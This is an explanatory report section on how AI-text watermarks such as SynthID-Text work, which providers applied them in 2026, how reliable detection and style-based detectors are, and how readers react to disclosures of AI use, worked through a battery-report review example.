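At an entropy of 0.5, the signal is weak with 50 tokens but very strong with 200. At an entropy of 0.1, 200 tokens are almost useless, and detection requires thousands. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows with log(1/error rate) ÷ entropy². Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 therefore doubles the number of tokens needed, while halving the entropy quadruples it. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proposes a test for the same scheme that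 should need fewer tokens.

The key can't affect the choice of word where only one word fits. Aaronson gives the example of a list of the first 200 prime numbers, and Anthropic gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. In the battery report, a table of readings copied from the log would carry almost no mark, while the surrounding description of the test would carry more. Invented readings would carry more of the mark than copied ones, because many numbers would be plausible. But each reading is only a few tokens long, so the board couldn't use a detector to pick out the invented ones.

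### Tournament sampling

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, the method Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. It settles each choice with a knockout tournament. A version with three rounds works like this:

1. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, with repeats. It might draw "overcast" five times and "grey" three times.
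2. It uses the key and the previous four tokens to give each word a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. The word with the higher number for that round wins, and the software breaks ties at random.
4. The four winners meet in the second round and the last two in the third. The final winner is the next token.

The detector recalculates the 0s and 1s for the words in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. If two words are equally likely, the winners of the first round average 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99 per cent, they average only 0.505, because nearly every pair consists of the same word twice. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, though each extra round adds less evidence because earlier rounds have reduced the entropy.

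Google tested whether a watermark makes the writing worse, using nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some of them watermarked. The rates at which users gave a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent between watermarked and unwatermarked responses, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Detection rates vary widely. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text on two models with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The detector caught 39 per cent of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400, but did little better than chance on computer code. In *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), which tested a small Llama model, the detector caught 75.1 per cent of the shorter texts and 93.8 per cent of the longer ones, even with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The two tests used different models and texts,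 and their rates may not apply to a battery report. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word, which leaves less room for a mark.

### Who marks text in late 2026

Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatory providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The Code acknowledges that watermarks are less reliable in such text than in very long text, so it lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until the technology improves. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and providers can test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

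Each provider has its own key, so a reviewer who doesn't know which model a company used may have to try several detectors. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for example with a shared detector or a public signal in the text that shows which detector to use.

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marks apply worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

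Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. So a public body that licenses batteries might get access, but a manager reading a consultant's report probably would not.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and according to the magazine Information Age, Google now marks most of its AI-generated text. In late 2025, Aaronson complained in *Theory and AI Alignment* that people had to apply to use Google's detector and that the company had been "stingy" with access. Meta and Microsoft have also agreed to the Code.

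OpenAI never used Aaronson's scheme. He writes that this was partly because the company worried that customers would hate the idea and leave. In August 2026, an OpenAI help page still described text watermarks as a goal. In October, the company announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). Developers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). A report drafted with ChatGPT outside the EU may therefore have no watermark.

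Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people have no way to test for Claude's watermark. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson gave two reasons for keeping a watermark's key secret. Anyone with the key could keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, or add the watermark to text the model did not generate. He did not know how to build a scheme in which everyone could detect the watermark but only the provider could add it.

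So reviewers have to take the provider's word for the result. Aaronson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how the police could be sure that OpenAI had run the test if a positive result would get the company into trouble. This is less of a worry for the battery report, because the AI provider has no stake in the pack.

### Four histories of the same report

Anthropic states that a detection means Claude was likely involved at some point. A detection doesn't identify the user or the conversation, and it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words come from the original, so there may be too little of the mark to detect even if Claude outputs the whole text again.

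Suppose the board tests a report and considers four histories equally likely. A model wrote the report from instructions, translated an engineer's report, proofread it, or never touched it. With invented detection rates, the board can work out the probability of each history after the test:

| History | Chance of a detection | Probability after a detection | Probability after no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
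| Written by the model | 0.95 | 47% | 2.5% |
| Translated by the model | 0.95 | 47% | 2.5% |
| Proofread by the model | 0.10 | 5% | 45% |
| Untouched by the model | 0.01 | 0.5% | 50% |

A detection is 95 times as likely if the model wrote the report as it is if the model never touched it, so a detection nearly rules out an untouched report. But it is equally likely if the model only translated the report, so it can't help the board tell translation from writing. That difference matters a great deal, because a translated report may have been written by an engineer who took every figure from the logs, while a model that wrote the report may have made up half of it. To find out which happened, the board would have to ask for the original-language version.

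A watermark detector can't show whether the model had evidence for what it wrote. A report could carry a strong mark whether the model wrote it from test logs or from memory.

The chance that a detection is a false alarm also depends on the starting probabilities. If 97 per cent of the reports the board receives are untouched and each of the other histories accounts for 1 per cent, a report that triggers a detection still has a 33 per cent chance of being untouched. A board that tests thousands of mostly human-written documents should therefore expect many false alarms among its detections. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more marked text.

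The table's result for reports with no detection assumes that every tool leaves a mark the board can test for. If half of the reports that a model wrote, translated or proofread came from tools without one, the chance that a model wrote or translated a report with no detection would rise from 5 to 35 per cent. Dathathri and colleagues warn that watermarks are hard to enforce on open-source models, which people can run on their own computers.

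### Edited and forged marks

Rewriting weakens a watermark, because each changed word removes some of the evidence and can affect the calculation for the next few words. Light editing usually leaves part of the watermark, while a complete rewrite removes it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Aaronson acknowledged that enough effort would defeat his scheme.

OpenAI has published figures for its own watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If the detector meets that target, the likelihood ratios are:

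| Passage | Detection | No detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 | 0.20 |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17 | 0.84 |

After the edits, detecting the watermark is still good evidence that the model was involved, but failing to detect it provides less than a deciban of evidence that the model wasn't. These figures are for short passages, and a 20-page report would give the detector far more text.

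The board might want to test each passage separately to find which parts a model wrote. If it divides a report written entirely by people into 50 passages and tests each at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. To lower that chance, it would need a stricter threshold for each passage, and would then miss more of the marked passages. *TextSeal* includes a search for locating marked regions in a longer text. Measuring how much of a text carries the mark is harder than detecting that some of it does. In simulations of very predictable text, *Detecting Is Not Counting* (2026) found no test design that could certify even 20 per cent of the tokens in a 128-token passage as marked.

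People can also forge watermarks. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites ETH Zurich research, presented in 2024, in which attackers added a watermark to human-written text for less than $50, with a success rate of over 80 per cent. They attacked earlier schemes, so that rate may not apply to Claude's watermark. A rival who wanted to discredit the battery company could try to plant a watermark in a copy of its report, so the board should test the file it received from the company, not one from somebody else.

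### Detectors that judge style

Companies such as Pangram sell software that looks for stylistic signs of AI writing and doesn't need a watermark key. Anthropic mentions two such signs, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". These detectors can cover models that have no watermark, and they don't need the AI provider's help.

Error rates are harder to establish for style-based detectors than for watermarks. A provider can calculate a watermark's false-positive rate mathematically, because a person without the key can't systematically favour the words the watermark favours. A style-based detector's rate has to come from samples of human writing, and it may be different for another subject or group of writers. Dathathri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these detectors performed inconsistently, did badly on text unlike their training data and might wrongly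 flag non-native speakers more often. The detectors also need retraining as models change, and they can miss AI use, as they did in most of the medical papers whose authors had disclosed it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* concluded in June 2026 that methods for detecting unmarked AI content were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written reports, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written reports by engineers who are native English speakers and 5 per cent of those by non-native speakers. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 80 for native speakers and 16 for non-native speakers. If one report in five is AI-written in both groups, a flagged report has a 95 per cent chance of being AI-written if its author is a native speaker, and an 80 per cent chance otherwise. A board that used the 95 per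 cent figure for everyone would expect to be wrong about only one in 20 flagged engineers, but would wrongly accuse one in five of the flagged non-native speakers.

### Checking a company's declaration

A watermark is most useful to the board for testing what the company has declared. Suppose the company says it used Claude only to proofread the battery report, and the board thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this is true and a 20 per cent chance that Claude wrote the report. At the detection rates used above, a detection is 9.5 times as likely if Claude wrote the report as if it only proofread it. A detection would therefore lower the chance that the declaration is true to about 30 per cent.

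That is a good reason to ask questions, but not enough to reject the application. The engineer may have asked for a proofread and received a heavier edit than she realised. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson suggested that AI companies could let users share a link to an authorised copy of a conversation, as a simpler way to prove what a model had written. The board could ask for such a link to see what the engineer requested, how much Claude changed, and any test logs she had pasted in.

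## How readers respond to disclosures of AI use

If the conversation shows that Claude only proofread the battery report, the board knows that the company's disclosure was accurate. The board still has to react sensibly to the disclosure, and in many experiments readers responded more to the mention of AI than to what the AI did.

### Lower trust and better judgement

Reviewers need to know whether a disclosure helps readers tell sound documents from unsound ones, because only this can show that readers' trust has become better calibrated, meaning closer to how often such documents turn out to be right. Most studies instead measure whether a disclosure lowers trust.

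Suppose a board receives 100 reports, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain serious errors. With invented figures, two disclosures could have these effects:

| Disclosure | Sound reports accepted | Unsound reports accepted | All reports accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |
| "Made with AI" | 56 | 8 | 64 | 68 |
| A list of claims without data | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

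The board accepts fewer reports with either disclosure, so both lower trust. But the label leads to 12 more wrong decisions, while the list leads to 8 fewer. A survey that asked board members only how much they trusted the reports would not show this difference.

Readers can have good reason to trust a text less when it discloses AI use. Most experiments show everyone the same text and change only the label, which can show whether the label affects readers but not whether they are wrong to react. People who can't check a text have to judge it by what they know of similar texts. In American newspapers, articles flagged for AI use contained invented claims far more often than human-written ones, so some loss of trust would be reasonable there, even for an article that was accurate.

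### How far trust falls

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how people react when someone discloses using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell in all of them. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure stated that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output.

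Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attribute the drop in trust to doubts about legitimacy. People see someone who uses AI as departing from normal practice and as less committed to the work and less authentic. These judgements are not about whether the work is correct, so a review board has little reason to care whether an engineer seems authentic if her figures match the logs. Schilke and Reimann left competence out of their explanation because AI use could suggest either a more capable worker or one who depends too much on the tool.

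The effect on a text can be much smaller. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. About half saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans and found that AI labels did not make the messages less persuasive. A reader may therefore rate a labelled text as less accurate and still be persuaded by it.

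The wording of a label can also matter. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider that compared three labels. The 415 American participants read a short fashion story attributed to either Reuters or a company blog. Their average credibility rating for the story, on a seven-point scale, was 5.03 with the label "AI-influenced", 4.41 with "AI-assisted" and 3.85 with "AI-generated". The label did not significantly affect trust in the publisher. A footnote explained the three terms, so readers may have been responding sensibly to different amounts of human work. But a company that can choose its own label has a reason to choose "AI-influenced" because it makes the story more credible.

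Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes research with 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. In a survey linked from real disclosures, 42 per cent of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 per cent said more likely. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer. Trusting News also ran a controlled experiment with 3,995 Americans, in which disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents slightly lowered trust in the outlet. The drop for stories that AI had drafted and a person had edited was not statistically significant. Trust did not clearly fall more for drafting than for transcription, although drafting gives a model more room to invent things.

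### Telling true claims from false ones

Few experiments test whether a label helps people tell accurate material from inaccurate material. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by Altay and Gilardi. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI system had written them.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on AI-generated images made people doubt the images, as intended, but also made them less likely to believe the accompanying claims, including true ones.

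A label can even make readers' judgements less accurate. In a 2024 experiment in China, 433 people rated eight AI-written social media posts about food and health, half of them misleading. A red label saying that AI had generated the post made the accurate posts seem less credible and the misleading ones more credible. This may be because some readers think of machines as objective. The experiment used only eight posts on two topics, so the result needs repeating, but it shows why researchers have to measure reactions to true and false claims separately.

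### Professional reviewers

Most of these participants were reading news or social media and had no duty to find errors. Some of the best evidence about people with that duty comes from software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study of 28 developers who could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When the researchers told them that a model had generated the code, they searched and verified more and repaired it better. The disclosure improved their work because it prompted them to check, and code is easier to check than a battery report.

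A larger experiment, reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), found no such benefit. It asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a code change labeled as either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. This would be a problem for a board whose applicants nearly all use AI.

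Some evidence comes from peer review, but it concerns AI use that a detector found rather than use that authors disclosed. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma, Joachims and Dean that human reviewers gave lower scores to weak papers with detected AI text, but did not mark down strong papers for it. This would help separate strong papers from weak ones. However, the weak papers with AI text may have been worse than the other weak papers to begin with.

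Knowing the source can also change how people treat human work. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) asked authors to edit scientific abstracts written by people or by AI. When told the source, they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts but treated the AI-generated ones much as before. The researchers call this a social adjustment. Review board members might similarly go easier on a report if they knew an engineer had written it.

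Comparable experiments with judges, auditors and regulators are hard to find. None of the studies above gave professional reviewers a disclosure stating which claims somebody had checked and against what. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves it to future research to establish which evidence, such as provenance traces or validation logs, improves the review of AI-written code.

Researchers could test this with the battery report. They could plant five errors among the 20 claims that had no data, give reviewers time for ten checks, and vary the disclosure. Reviewers who chose claims at random from all 100 would find an average of 0.5 errors, and those who chose at random from the 20 would find 2.5. A disclosure that brought reviewers closer to 2.5 would be useful even if it lowered their trust in the company.

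### Does more detail help?

People generally say they want detailed disclosures, but they can still react badly to the detail. In *Transparency is More Than a Label* (Cools, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), the 21 focus group participants wanted disclosures to be clear, visible and detailed.

Prajod and colleagues tested how readers respond to disclosures of AI use in political and lifestyle news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and analysed the results for 34. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read eight with a one-line disclosure, and the other read eight with a paragraph describing the AI's tasks, the human review and how to report errors. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and said after each session whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

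| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Sessions ending in a subscription | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed disclosure significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Subscriptions fell overall, but the drop was just short of statistical significance. Participants looked up more sources after either kind of disclosure, which a review board would welcome even if trust fell. But they most often said they did so because the topic interested them. The session without disclosures also always came first, so some of the change may have come from practice or boredom.

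Trusting News found the opposite in its experiment with 3,995 people. Confidence in the outlet rose as the label added an explanation of how the newsroom had used AI, a statement that a person had reviewed the result, and the reason for using AI. Even so, confidence was highest with no label or with a label stating that nobody had used AI.

The larger experiment deserves more weight, but the two experiments also tested different kinds of detail. For lightly edited articles, the short disclosure used by Prajod and colleagues mentioned only an extra layer of editing. The long one mentioned help with structure, language and fact-checking, so it gave more detail about the process but also suggested greater AI involvement. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

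Detail can also overload people. Six participants told Prajod and colleagues that readers would probably skip the long version, and some compared it to a cookie notice. The researchers had excluded six others who missed or did not read a disclosure in at least one session, despite being told to read it. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, notes that a one-line disclosure has a different drawback: readers may waste effort looking for signs of the AI use it mentions but does not explain. Readers in the experiment suggested a short label with more detail on request. But in a second Trusting News experiment, with 2,008 people, only 44 per cent noticed labels that appeared when they moved the cursor over them, compared with more than 80 per cent for labels in the sidebar or below the article.

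The format of a disclosure can change how readers interpret it. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, showed 32 people news articles with four kinds of disclosure: text, a timeline organised by role, a timeline organised by task, and a chatbot that answered questions. Text was the least effective at explaining how people and AI had worked together, and the chatbot gave the most depth. The role-based timeline made the AI's part seem larger in mostly human-written articles, while the task-based timeline drew attention to human involvement in mostly AI-written ones. A company could choose whichever timeline made its process look better without stating anything false.

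Some details in a disclosure affect readers' trust without helping them judge accuracy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason for using them was to protect privacy than when it was to save money, though neither reason affects whether an image is accurate. Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI*, based on a survey of 2,000 Americans, advises newsrooms to highlight human involvement and explain how AI use benefits the audience. Newsrooms have good reasons to do this, but a careless company could use the same language to win unearned trust.

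The amount of detail is a poor measure of a disclosure's value. Readers of the paragraph used by Prajod and colleagues were told that people had reviewed the article, but it did not help them find a weak claim. Prajod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which naming the sources behind an AI-generated article reduced the loss of trust. A list of sources is more useful to a reviewer than a general assurance because the reviewer can check the sources.

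### Unlabelled documents

Labelling some items can change how people see the rest. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with images that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, three of those six images carried a label. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. AI had also generated or altered three of the unlabelled images, so some of the extra trust may have gone to those.

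*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Explaining which content gets labelled may not prevent this. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research on credibility warnings found that items without a warning gained credibility even after researchers had explained which items would carry one.

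These experiments did not test professional reports. Readers can also lose trust in unlabelled text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines marketplace reviews in which readers suspect that unlabelled books are AI-written. Once people know that some AI text is unlabelled, they can suspect any text without a label.

How much extra trust an unlabelled document deserves depends on how reliably authors disclose AI use. Suppose half of the reports a board receives are AI-drafted, and that 10 per cent of the claims in those reports are wrong, compared with 5 per cent in the others. If only one AI-drafted report in 40 carries a label, the error rate among unlabelled reports is 7.47 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent across all reports, so a missing label should make almost no difference to readers' trust. If every AI-drafted report carried a label, the error rate among unlabelled reports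 would be 5 per cent, and the extra trust would be justified.

### Why honest authors may stay silent

The experiments by Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosing AI use makes people trust an author less. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so requiring it may not solve the problem. Schilke and Reimann argue that this loss of trust could encourage people to hide their AI use, and penalise those who follow the rules even when their work is just as good.

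Ober reports that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people admitted it themselves. But an author's incentive to disclose also depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose admitting AI use lowers trust by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30. An author who cares only about trust does better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 60 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, silence lowers trust by only 1.5 points on average.

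This penalty may not explain why so few authors disclose AI use. The experiments measured how audiences react, not what authors decide, and some authors don't know the rules. Not everyone punishes disclosure, either. Half of the 34 participants in Prajod and colleagues' study said they would think well of an outlet that disclosed its AI use. In the Trusting News survey, more than 40 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly said a disclosure made them more likely to trust the story. Reimann expects that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more familiar, though his experiments still found it among frequent users.

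A board can reduce the incentive to hide AI use if it uses admissions to decide what to check instead of holding them against applicants. In the example above, if admitting AI use lowered trust by only 3 points, applicants would do better to admit it whenever the chance of exposure was above 10 per cent. The board could raise that chance by asking a random sample of applicants for their logs.
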